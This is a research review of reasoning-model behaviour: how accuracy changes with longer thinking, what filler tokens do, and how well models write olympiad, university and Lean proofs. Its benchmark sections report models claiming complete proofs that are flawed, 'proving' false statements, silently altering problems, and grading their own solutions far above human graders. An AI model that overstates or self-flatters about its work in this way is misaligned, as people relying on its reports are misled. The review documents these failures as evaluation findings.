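Accuracy rose and then fell as thinking grew longer. On GSM8K, the smallest model scored 82.2% with its normal 385 thinking tokens, 87.3% with about 1,100, and 70.3% with about 16,000. On MATH500, it gained 1.5 points when its thinking grew from about 2,700 to 5,000 tokens, but at 16,000 it scored 78.3%, below its normal 83.2%.

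They explain the curve by variance. In their simplified model, an answer is a number drawn from a normal distribution with mean *μ*_π and variance *σ*_π², and the reward is a bell curve of variance *σ*_r² around the best answer, *μ*_r. The expected reward is

*E* = 1/√(2π(*σ*_r² + *σ*_π²)) · exp(−(*μ*_r − *μ*_π)² / (2(*σ*_r² + *σ*_π²))).

If the answers cluster tightly around the wrong place, more spread lets some of them land near the best one, so the exponential term grows. With too much spread, most answers land far from the best one, and the first factor shrinks. For a distance of 3 between the two means and *σ*_r = 1, the expected reward is 0.010 when *σ*_π² is 0.25, 0.081 when it is 8, and 0.038 when it is 99. The average answer never improves, which is why Ghosal and colleagues call the early gains an illusion.

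To test the idea, they sampled several final answers after each added "Wait" and measured the entropy of those answers. On GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 with normal thinking to 2.79 at about 6,100 tokens. On MATH500, it rose from 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy was improving, and reached 3.0 at about 16,000 tokens.

The later decline fits this explanation well, since a model that keeps doubting a correct answer will eventually give others. Variance has a harder time explaining the early gain. A mathematical answer is right or wrong, and randomly varying a wrong one rarely produces the right one. On a benchmark where the model already gets 82% right, more variation should usually do more harm than good. The first "Wait" may instead have led the model to find real mistakes. Checking whether the most common answer to each problem was correct more often would help to decide between the two explanations,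 because random variation alone would seldom replace a wrong most common answer with a right one.

The role of a "wait" also depends on where it falls. Hwang and colleagues interrupted traces at many points and measured the probability of the correct answer at each. In traces that ended correctly, this probability usually rose in one sudden jump. A "wait" tended to introduce a new idea before the jump and a recheck of an answer the model had already found after it. A "Wait" added at the end of the thinking often comes after the jump, when there may be nothing left to correct.

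Qian and colleagues also extended the thinking of the 8-billion-parameter model, using words such as "So" and "Hmm", and reported steady gains. On GSM8K, accuracy kept rising beyond about 1,000 tokens, where the unmodified model leveled off. On AIME 2024, the method outperformed the unmodified model at budgets above 6,144 tokens. Ghosal and colleagues tested the same model and found that its accuracy eventually fell. The two results are compatible if Qian and colleagues stopped before the decline.

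Extra tokens can be more useful in separate attempts than in one longer attempt. With a budget of 16,000 tokens on GSM8K, repeatedly adding "Wait" lowered the smallest model's accuracy by about 12 points from its normal level. Using the same budget for independent short traces and taking the most common answer raised accuracy about 10 points above that level.

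## Replacing the thinking with dots and numbers

A model that cannot write "wait" still produces pages of working, which could help in two ways. The working records intermediate results for later use, and each token, whatever it is, gives the model another round of computation. To separate the two effects, researchers replace the working with filler that is the same for every problem, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300. The model must answer immediately after the filler, whereas NoThinking still lets it write out a solution. Filler contains no information about the problem, so such information can't explain any gain in accuracy.

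### Serial and parallel computation

Almost all large language models are transformers, which pass every token through a fixed stack of layers. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers. Within each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, but only as computed by the layer below. However long the text is, a calculation in DeepSeek-V3 can therefore go through at most 61 successive layers before the model produces the next token.

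Suppose a model has to start from 3 and square repeatedly, keeping only the remainder on division by 101. The results begin 9, 81, 97, 16, 54, 88. Each squaring needs the previous result, so the work is serial, and given enough squarings, a model that has to do them all before writing its first token runs out of layers. If the model writes down 9, that token becomes input to the first layer, and the next squaring can use all 61 layers. A hundred written results allow about 6,100 layers of successive work. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reports that written steps greatly improved accuracy on repeated squaring and similar tasks, especially for transformers with few layers.

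A dot also goes through all 61 layers and can hold a partial result. But the next input token is another dot regardless of that result. Later tokens can use the partial result through attention, but only in layers above the one that computed it, so a hundred dots do not lengthen the longest possible chain of calculations. They do let the model do more calculations in parallel, which could help with finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, for example, because the model can test different pairs at different dots.

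The formal versions of these statements describe what happens as the input length *n* grows, and they use two classes of problems, P and TC⁰. P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of *n*. TC⁰ contains those that circuits can solve with polynomially many gates and a depth that stays the same as *n* grows. The row on filler comes from *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025). *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves or cites the results in the other rows.

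| Tokens before the answer | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰ |
| Polynomially many filler tokens | Exactly TC⁰ |
| About log *n* written tokens | At most those solvable with logarithmic memory |
| About *n* written tokens | At least those solvable by a machine with finitely many states |
| Polynomially many written tokens | Exactly P |

Merrill and Sabharwal derive the last two rows from a comparison with Turing machines, the standard abstract model of a computer. Let TIME(*t*) be the problems a Turing machine can solve in about *t* steps, and CoT(*t*) those a transformer can solve with about *t* written tokens. Then, ignoring logarithmic factors on the right,

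TIME(*t*) ⊆ CoT(*t*) ⊆ TIME(*t*² + *n*²).

For the first inclusion, the transformer writes one token per step of the machine. Unlike a dot, each token records the symbol the machine wrote on its tape and the direction it moved. To determine what the machine reads next, the transformer adds up the moves to get the current position, finds the last time the machine was there, and retrieves the symbol it wrote then.

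A model can also solve more problems when it is allowed longer written working. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that for any reasonable function *r*(*n*) ≥ *n* and any *ε* > 0, some problems can be solved with about *r*(*n*)^(1+*ε*) written tokens but not with about *r*(*n*).

A transformer without written steps corresponds to a circuit of fixed depth. Polynomially many dots make that circuit wider but no deeper, so filler cannot take the transformer beyond TC⁰, though it can still help within that limit. London and Kanade (2025) prove in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* that certain narrow, low-precision transformers can solve strictly more problems with filler than without it. In their experiments, two-layer transformers with filler learned to tell whether a string contains an odd number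 of 1s, which they apparently could not learn without it. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) find in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that the power of a transformer with filler depends mainly on its depth and numerical precision.

The claim that written steps can do more than filler assumes that TC⁰ and P are different. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) points out that theorists generally believe this but nobody has proved it. The theorems also concern ideal weights and inputs of unlimited length. A real problem with four or five steps may fit within 61 layers, so only experiments can show whether a trained model gains from filler.

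### Learning to use dots

The first experiments on commercial models found no benefit from filler tokens. Tamera Lanham obtained negative results with Claude, and *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* (Sachan, 2023) later reported similar results for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.

A year later, *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that a small transformer, with four layers and 34 million parameters, could learn to use dots. In one task, it received a list of numbers and had to decide whether any three of them add up to zero in each digit position, counting only the last digit of each sum. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10. The model reached 100% accuracy with dots before the answer, but without them its accuracy stayed low on the longer lists, even after five times as many training steps.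 On a second task, matching pairs in a disguised list, it reached 94% with dots.

Whether the model learned to use the dots depended on the training examples. Pfau and colleagues mixed examples that used dots with examples that wrote out the sum of every pair. These sums are independent, so separate dots can compute them in parallel. When the written examples instead contained steps that relied on earlier steps, as ordinary reasoning does, the model did not learn to use the dots.

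More recent large models benefit without any such training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) found gains in several Claude and Gemini models but none in GPT-4. The earliest model with a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus, which did better when the prompt repeated the problem several times.

### What happens at the dots

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, examined how two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, use filler. Neither is a reasoning model. They had to answer four kinds of question:

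- A recalled fact plus a given number, such as the atomic number of silicon plus 62.
- The sum of two recalled facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon.
- A letter from a recalled name, such as the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana.
- A small system of equations with made-up variable names. One example amounts to *bec* = 50 and *cad* = 2*bec* − 21, followed by a question about 2*cad* − 29. The prompt also defines variables that the answer does not need.

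The prompt began with an instruction to reply with only the answer and a note about the filler. Five solved examples followed, each with its own filler. The prompt ended with the question, a line such as "Filler: . . . . .", and "Answer:". The next table gives accuracy with and without filler. Kimi K2 received an easier version of the equations.

| Task | DeepSeek V3, no filler | With filler | Kimi K2, no filler | With filler |
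|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One fact plus a number | 54% | 72% | – | – |
| Two facts | 21% | 24% | 27% | 36% |
| Letter of a name | 61% | 70% | 69% | 75% |
| System of equations | 31% | 61% | 18% | 36% |

The gain for DeepSeek V3 ranges from three to thirty percentage points. On the sum of two facts, a counting sequence used as filler changed about 9% of all its answers from wrong to right, so it must also have changed many from right to wrong. Dots, numbers and the alphabet worked about equally well on the first task, while scrambled sequences did worse. Filler placed before the question did not help, as one would expect, because attention only reaches backward and those tokens have no access to the question.

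Brauer and colleagues found that filler also helped a reasoning model, Kimi K2.5, when they gave it an empty thinking block. Its accuracy rose from 39% to 48% on two-fact questions and from 31% to 46% on the equations. Filler also helped when the model wrote it itself. When it produced 25 counting tokens as asked, it solved 45.8% of the equations, compared with 28.7% without filler.

Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to see what the models compute at the dots. This technique converts a model's internal state at one layer and one token into the word or number the model would most likely output if processing stopped there. For the sum of two facts, the first number appeared at the early dots and the second at later ones. When DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, the sum then appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both numbers were usually still present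 but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

A number could be present at the dots without affecting the answer, so Brauer and colleagues copied the internal states at the dots from one problem into another. In 500 pairs of problems that added the same number to different facts, the copy moved the first problem's answer from 96th to 11th place among the second problem's possible next tokens and made it the output in 13% of cases. In the equations, the copy changed about 35% of answers but produced the other problem's answer in only 6%. The states at the dots therefore influence the result, although most of the changed answers in the equations matched neither problem's answer.

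For the sum of two facts, the location of each number mattered too. With 50 dots, copying only the 12 positions where the first number tended to be readable had 93% of the effect of copying all 53 filler positions. Copying the other 41 had little effect.

The equations allow a direct comparison with written reasoning. In the example above, the model needs the values 50, 100, 79, 158 and 129, in that order. Without filler, these values all appear at the answer position, with early values in lower layers and later ones in higher layers. With 25 dots, the values follow the same order from lower to higher layers but are spread across the dots. With written reasoning, each value appears just before the token where the model writes it.

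Computation over filler thus resembles a single pass spread over more positions, as the theory predicts. Brauer and colleagues base this on a visual comparison of averages for one task, and they do not claim that the two methods use different algorithms. It is unclear why more positions help so much with a serial chain. The model may use different dots for different variables, including the irrelevant ones, and so mix them up less often.

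### Gains that depend on the filler

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) compared 13 models, using counting from 1 to 100 as the filler. The tasks in the next table are multiplying two four-digit numbers and evaluating expressions with five to seven nested operations. Each prompt included ten solved examples.

| Model | Nested arithmetic, no filler | With filler | Multiplication, no filler | With filler |
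|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest gain in the study, from 61.7% to 91.7% on nested arithmetic. This result is less reliable than the others because the model's interface does not let researchers write the filler into the reply themselves, which may have biased the sample.

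Qwen3-235B gained nothing from counting but benefited from other kinds of filler. On multiplication, the fillers that hurt it most with no solved examples in the prompt helped it most with five or ten. The larger Qwen3.5-397B scored 90.6% on multiplication without filler and close to zero after lists of animals, fruits or colors. After these lists, it wrote long answers instead of short ones. Filler can therefore change how a model responds as well as how much it computes.

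Baherwani and colleagues prevented Qwen3-235B's filler from drawing on any earlier text, and it still improved the model's multiplication when no solved examples were given. The filler could not have held partial results, because it had no access to the question. They suggest that it may have shifted the model's attention or the positions of the other tokens. This does not contradict the copying experiments, which used other models and tasks, but a gain from filler does not by itself prove that the model worked on the problem in the filler.

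Training did not make the effect reliable either. After reinforcement learning with filler, Qwen3-235B came to strongly prefer certain word lists but gained no lasting advantage from them. Smaller models give mixed results on mathematics. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (Jang, Yang and Augenstein, 2025) reports that a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model did best on MATH-500 with 256 added tokens, while a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model hardly benefited. Very long filler usually lowered accuracy.

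### Filler compared with written reasoning

Baherwani and colleagues report that filler never matched ordinary written reasoning. Greenblatt's tests on competition mathematics show how large the difference can be. He used 907 mostly easy problems, about 600 of them from an American middle-school competition and most of the rest from Hungarian high-school competitions. In one problem, the task is to count the ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. The answer is 7 × 5 × 3 = 105.

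| Model | Immediate answer | After counting to 300 | Problem stated five times |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4% | 46.1% | 46.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.2% | 30.4% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4 | 16.6% | 16.9% | 16.5% |

With up to 12,000 tokens of written reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the problems. Filler therefore improved its accuracy about an eighth as much as reasoning did. More filler would not have closed the gap, since accuracy was 51.5% after counting to 1,000 and 50.2% after counting to 3,000. On these problems, most of the benefit of thinking seems to depend on what the model writes.

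The prompt told the model that the filler would give it extra space to process the problem, so Greenblatt also checked whether this wording explained the gain. Without that explanation, Claude Opus 4.5 still scored 50.4%. When the prompt mentioned filler but did not include any, the model scored 45.8%, about the same as with an immediate answer. Dots and nonsense Latin worked about as well as counting.

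The extra computation may help mainly with arithmetic. On generated expressions with five to seven operations, counting to 100 raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 46.8% to 58.7%. Baherwani and colleagues later found almost exactly the same result. The same filler lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 53.2% to 31.8%, although repeating the problem improved it. Greenblatt notes that many of the competition problems involve a lot of arithmetic, so better calculation could account for the whole gain on those problems.

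All these tasks end in a number, a letter or a yes-or-no answer after a short computation. A proof needs many dependent steps, and a formal prover needs those steps written out. In a pipeline like DSP+, the dots would be useless to the model that writes the sketch, because the partial results exist only inside the model that processed them. Filler might improve the draft that follows it, but none of these experiments had a model write a draft.

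Written reasoning can be useful even when people can't read it. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) trained models to replace their reasoning with a short sequence of new tokens that had no meaning at first. The models performed comparably on MATH-500 to models using ordinary written reasoning, with up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens. The model chooses each token, so the sequence can vary from problem to problem, unlike a fixed row of dots. The tokens can therefore carry intermediate results back to the model's first layer, much as written numbers do.

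## Rigorous proof: reasoning and non-reasoning models compared

By early 2025, the best reasoning models did about as well as top human contestants in mathematical competitions that ask only for a number. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models could also write proofs, using the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) just after they came out. Of the models released before the competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with about 25% of the points, and none of the others reached 5%.

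### The 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad

The four graders had each competed for a national team at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stage of selection for one. Two of them independently marked each of the six problems out of 7 points, for a maximum total of 42. The graders wrote a marking scheme for every problem. Problem 1, for example, was to prove that, for any fixed positive integers *k* and *d*, all the digits of *n*ᵏ in base 2*n* are greater than *d* for every large enough odd *n*. A solution earned one point for a formula for the digits, three for rewriting it in a form that is easy to bound, two for the bound and one for finishing the argument.

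Each model made four attempts at each problem. The graders saw only the final response, not the thinking, and for the first batch of models they did not see the model's name either. The table shows eight of the eleven models.

| Model | Average score, of 42 | Share of points |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 12.6 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 25% |
| o3 | 9.1 | 22% |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 19% |
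| DeepSeek-R1, original version | 2.0 | 5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.5 | 4% |
| QwQ-32B | 1.2 | 3% |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 2% |

Petrov and colleagues later added o3, o4-mini and the newer version of R1, which came out after the competition. Even the top four models got most of their points from Problems 1 and 4, the two easiest. The other seven produced 168 solutions, of which only one, by Grok 3, received full marks.

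QwQ-32B, which scored 3%, writes the drafts in DSP+. It can evidently be useful there without being able to write rigorous proofs at this level, because miniF2F is easier and Lean catches its mistakes.

Logical errors were the most common. On Problem 2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet proved a statement for one index and then used it for all of them. o3-mini often called a step trivial when the proof depended on it. Many models tried the same wrong strategy in all four attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited theorems that the graders could not find. The models claimed to have solved the problem in all but two attempts, both at Problem 2, in which o3 stated that it had no rigorous solution.

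Problem 5 is a good example of why final-answer accuracy had hidden such errors. It asks for all positive integers *k* such that

(1/(*n* + 1)) · Σ C(*n*, *i*)ᵏ, summed over *i* from 0 to *n*,

is an integer for every positive integer *n*. For *n* = 2, the expression is (2 + 2ᵏ)/3, which is an integer only if *k* is even, so every odd *k* is ruled out. Even values of *k* keep working in small cases. With *k* = 4, for instance, *n* = 3 gives 41 and *n* = 4 gives 362. A model could stop here and answer "all even *k*", which is correct and would earn full marks on a final-answer benchmark. But it would have skipped the hard part, a proof that every even *k* works for every *n*. No model averaged more than 0.3 of the 7 points on this problem.

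Petrov and colleagues often saw models generalize from small cases in this way. Models also tended to box a final answer when the problem required only a proof. Petrov and colleagues attribute the boxing to reinforcement learning, which usually rewards a single, clearly marked answer. For example, QwQ worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition in Problem 5, then boxed 2 as its answer.

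### Olympiad proofs since then

Scores rose quickly, and in July 2025 experimental systems from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard at the IMO with proofs in natural language. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, Google let its model think for longer, but also trained it on theorem-proving data, had it explore several solutions at once, and gave it general hints and a collection of good solutions to earlier problems. Publicly available models were well behind. Epoch AI's *We Didn't Learn Much From the IMO* recounts that the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved one problem of moderate difficulty in a test that counted the best of four attempts.

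*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a larger test, IMO-ProofBench, with 30 basic and 30 advanced problems. Human experts mark each proof out of 7. Google's gold-medal system, Gemini Deep Think, scored 65.7% on the advanced problems, while the best model from another company, Grok 4 Heavy, scored 23.3%. Eighteen of the advanced problems are new, which helps to detect memorized solutions. Grok 4 Heavy earned 76.2% of the points on the six problems taken from the 2025 USAMO but only 11.1% on the new ones.

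By March 2026, Google DeepMind's Aletheia had reached 91.9% on the advanced set, according to the leaderboard in Wizwand's *Mathematical Proof on IMO-ProofBench* (2026). *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes a pipeline built on ordinary Gemini models that came second to Aletheia in expert grading. Using the same model as an earlier pipeline, it more than doubled that pipeline's score on about a tenth of the budget. Much of the progress on this benchmark can therefore come from changing how a system uses a model.

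Almost every model did badly on the USAMO in 2025, but a year later the competition was nearly solved. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports scores from MathArena, a platform that regularly tests new models on mathematics. For the 2026 USAMO, three language models graded each proof, and people then reviewed all the solutions. The final-answer column in the next table covers several competitions, including a set of problems chosen for their difficulty. The last column shows results from BrokenArXiv, which asks models to prove false statements.

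| Model | Final answers | USAMO 2026 proofs | False statements not "proved" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% | 14.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.5% | 51.2% | 13.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% | 4.5% |

Final-answer accuracy was still a poor predictor of proof scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than GPT-5.4 on final answers but 21 percentage points worse on the USAMO. The USAMO has only six problems, too few to rank models of similar strength, but a gap this large is probably real. The graders also noticed differences in style that would matter for a draft. GPT-5.4 wrote clear proofs, divided into claims and lemmas, while Qwen3.5-397B often left out important details.

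The false statements reveal a weakness that olympiad problems cannot, because every olympiad problem has a solution. The MathArena team created them by altering results from the abstracts of recent papers, for example by reversing an implication. A model passed if it identified the statement as false or reported that it had no proof. GPT-5.4 failed on most statements, although its USAMO score was almost perfect. In a pipeline with a formal prover, Lean would reject a proof of a false statement, but the prover might first use its whole compute budget trying to find one.

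Results from other competitions are similar. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, running inside a system that checks and revises its proofs, scored 86% on the 2025 Putnam, which would have placed it among the top three human participants. The official jury graded its solutions. For the 2026 IMO, Cline's *deepseek wins imo gold on 12 cents* (2026) reports 42 of 42 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 41 for Claude Fable 5 and 30 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, with the gold-medal cutoff at 29. Cline had language models grade the proofs, but gave them reference solutions and concealed which model had written each proof.

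### DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 on the same problems

The olympiad results so far come from reasoning models, so they can't be used to measure how much thinking helps. IMO-ProofBench was also run on models without a thinking block. The most useful comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version) and DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version), because they share a base model. Luong and colleagues also tested both on short-answer problems.

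| Model | Reasoning model | Short answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 37.0% | 18.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 60.8% | 29.0% | 3.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | no | 45.8% | 19.5% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | no | 53.8% | 33.3% | 5.2% |
| o3 | yes | 61.1% | 54.8% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 68.2% | 55.2% | 17.6% |

R1 scored far higher than V3 on short answers and somewhat higher on basic proofs (61 of 210 points versus 39). On the advanced proofs, R1 scored 8 points and V3 scored 9. Both scores are so close to zero that the advanced set could hardly distinguish the two models.

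R1 and V3 differ in more than the thinking block. R1 went through much more reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, so it may have become better at mathematics in general. DeepSeek also trained V3 partly on output from an early R1-type model, which makes V3 a stronger baseline than a model that never learned from long traces.

The other models' results in the table suggest that the label "reasoning model" is a poor predictor of how well a model writes proofs. o3 and R1 scored almost the same on short answers, but o3 scored nearly twice as high as R1 on basic proofs and five times as high on advanced ones. Qwen3-235B-Instruct, which writes no thinking block, outscored R1 on basic proofs. Kimi-K2-Instruct outscored R1 on advanced proofs, but 9 of its 15 points came from the 2025 USAMO, whose problems were public before Kimi K2 was released.

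R1's advanced score is also hard to reconcile with the earlier test. Luong and colleagues gave R1 no points on the six USAMO problems, but Petrov and colleagues gave the same version 30%, including full marks for all four attempts at Problem 1. Luck is unlikely to explain the gap. The prompts, token limits, graders or services that ran the model may have differed. With the 12.6 points from the earlier test, R1 would have scored 9.8% on the advanced set, more than twice V3's score. The gap was reversed for o3, which scored 22% with Petrov and colleagues and 52% with Luong and colleagues.

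A closer comparison comes from *FormalProofBench* (2026), a set of graduate-level problems that require a Lean proof. On its leaderboard, DeepSeek V3.2 proved 8.0% of the problems without thinking and 3.0% with it. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had gained from its reasoning mode, but DeepSeek had trained that prover specifically to turn its plans into Lean. The two modes of V3.2 cost almost the same per problem, 12 and 13 cents, so the thinking mode apparently did not use much more computation overall. Both success rates are low, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.5 with thinking, reached 33.5%.

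### ProofGrid

Part of the difficulty with Lean is knowing its large library. ProofGrid avoids this by using very small formal languages whose rules fit in a short prompt. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of Language Models With Formal Proofs* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2025) presented the first version. The extended version, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), has 15 tasks and results for 24 models. The models write proofs, find errors in them or fill in missing parts, and a program checks the result.

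Most of the tasks use propositional logic, which combines statements with words such as "and", "or", "not" and "if". Suppose a model has to prove *B* from the premises "*A* or *B*" and "not *A*". It can split the proof into two cases. In the first, *A* is true, which contradicts "not *A*". Anything follows from a contradiction, including *B*. In the second case, *B* is true. The model must write each step as an application of a named rule.

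The basic proof-writing task has 400 such problems, which are larger than this one but typically use only three different letters. Three letters allow eight combinations of true and false, so it would be easy to check the conclusion by trying them all. The task is harder than that because it requires a derivation.

Many proofs fail for trivial reasons. In ProofGrid's language, "*p* and *q* and *r*" means "*p* and (*q* and *r*)". In one proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro treated it as "(*p* and *q*) and *r*", so it used a rule that extracts the left part to get "*p* and *q*", but the rule gives only *p*. The argument was otherwise sound. Arkoudas and Batzoglou therefore check every proof twice, once strictly and once with a program that tolerates slips such as missing brackets, a swapped left and right, or a double negation.

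| Model | Forgiving check | Strict check |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 60% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 | 35% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 93% |

R1 found a sound argument almost twice as often as V3 but wrote no more proofs that passed the strict check. Only about a third of its sound arguments were free of slips, compared with almost two thirds of V3's. *FATE* reported a more extreme case in 2025, in which R1 wrote correct arguments in algebra but no valid Lean. In both cases R1 was better at finding an argument, but most of that advantage would have been lost without something to correct the formal text. The scores of Claude Opus 4.5, a much newer model, show that the weakness was temporary.

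On MATH 500, a final-answer benchmark, the non-reasoning model GPT-4.1 scored 87.6% and the reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91%. On ProofGrid's basic proofs, they scored 35% and 94%. Thinking may not be the whole reason for the gap in proof scores, since the models come from different companies and differ in many ways, but the gap was barely visible in their final-answer scores. Two reasoning models can also have similar final-answer scores and differ widely on proofs. o4-mini slightly outperformed o3 on AIME 2025, but on a harder proof-writing task in ProofGrid, o3 scored 22% and o4-mini 6%.

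The hardest tasks remain far from solved. On one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 6 of 50 theorems. Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often write an invalid step in a proof and then reject the same step when given it on its own. Checking each step separately could therefore help these models correct their proofs, even without better reasoning.

### University proofs and automatic graders

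Proofs in ordinary language still need a grader. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading proofs for 272 problems at the advanced undergraduate and early graduate level. Five systems wrote the proofs, and a proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1. Gemini 3.0 Pro passed on 86.4% of the problems and GPT-5 Pro on 76.8%.

Success depended heavily on the field. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed every problem about differential equations, where a standard method often works, but only 27.3% in combinatorics and 15.8% in graph theory. Gonzalez and colleagues attribute the low scores to problems that require constructing a new object, such as a counterexample. However, graph theory had only 19 problems, and combinatorics may have had as few as 11, since its percentages are all multiples of one eleventh. Gemini 3.0 Pro passed 89.5%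 of the graph theory problems, so not all reasoning models were weak in that field.

In analysis, many proofs were nearly right but contained a fatal gap. A typical error is to confuse pointwise convergence with uniform convergence, which is stronger. For example, the functions *x*, *x*², *x*³ and so on are all continuous on the interval from 0 to 1. At each point they approach a limit, but the limit is 0 everywhere except at *x* = 1, where it is 1, so it is not continuous. The continuity of each function would guarantee a continuous limit only if the convergence were uniform, and here it is not.

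Models also changed problems to make them easier. In an algorithms problem, they assumed that a graph was finite so that an induction would end. In a graph theory problem, they assumed the result and ignored the condition that the graph must be connected. Gonzalez and colleagues cite an earlier study of such failures, *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), as evidence that reasoning models often reach correct answers through shortcuts or invented premises. That study introduced a collection of proof problems called RFMDataset.

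They then had seven language models grade the same proofs. The experts passed 67.7% overall. DeepSeek-V3 came closest, with 72.2%, but largely because its errors cancelled out. Out of every 1,000 proofs, the experts would pass 677 and fail 323. DeepSeek-V3 would wrongly fail 83 of the good proofs (12.3%) and wrongly pass 128 of the flawed ones (39.6%), so 18% of its 722 passes would be flawed proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro, which Gonzalez and colleagues consider the best judge overall, still passed 38.0% of the flawed proofs, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%.

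Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max, neither of which is a reasoning model, were the most generous judges in combinatorics, raising average scores by 0.36 and 0.30. They also tended to give higher marks to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, although the correlation was weak. GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such tendency. Thinking could explain the difference, but GPT-5.2 Pro is also newer and probably much stronger.

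Reasoning models can be poor graders too. When Petrov and colleagues had o3-mini grade solutions to the 2025 USAMO, it gave its own solutions 19.5 points on average, while human graders had given them 0.9. By 2026 some graders were much better. On that year's USAMO, human graders and GPT-5.4 both gave Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 47.0%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it 66.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 gave itself 58.9%.

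An automatic grader can rank models well and still misjudge individual proofs. Luong and colleagues built one from Gemini 2.5 Pro, giving it a reference solution and a marking scheme for each problem. Across 14 models, its average grades had a correlation with the experts' of 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. But in a separate test without reference solutions or marking schemes, the best of five models put only 54.0% of proofs into the right one of four categories, where guessing would give about 25%. For a system that must choose one written proof to formalize, accuracy on individual proofs matters more than accuracy in ranking models.

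### Research problems and the proofs of late 2026

In June 2026, AI systems attempted ten research-level problems in the second round of First Proof, a test organized by mathematicians. The best system solved six. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, paid experts met at Harvard for two days to review the proofs. They accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, the standard that journals call "accept with minor revisions". Some proofs were borderline, so the scores are slightly uncertain.

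First Proof's organizers admitted only publicly available models, which excluded Google's Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. According to Nature, OpenAI was the only large company to take part, with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Groups from UCLA, Princeton and ETH Zurich entered systems built on existing chatbots, in which one chatbot answers and another checks the answer. First Proof therefore compares complete systems, so checking may contribute as much as thinking to a good result.

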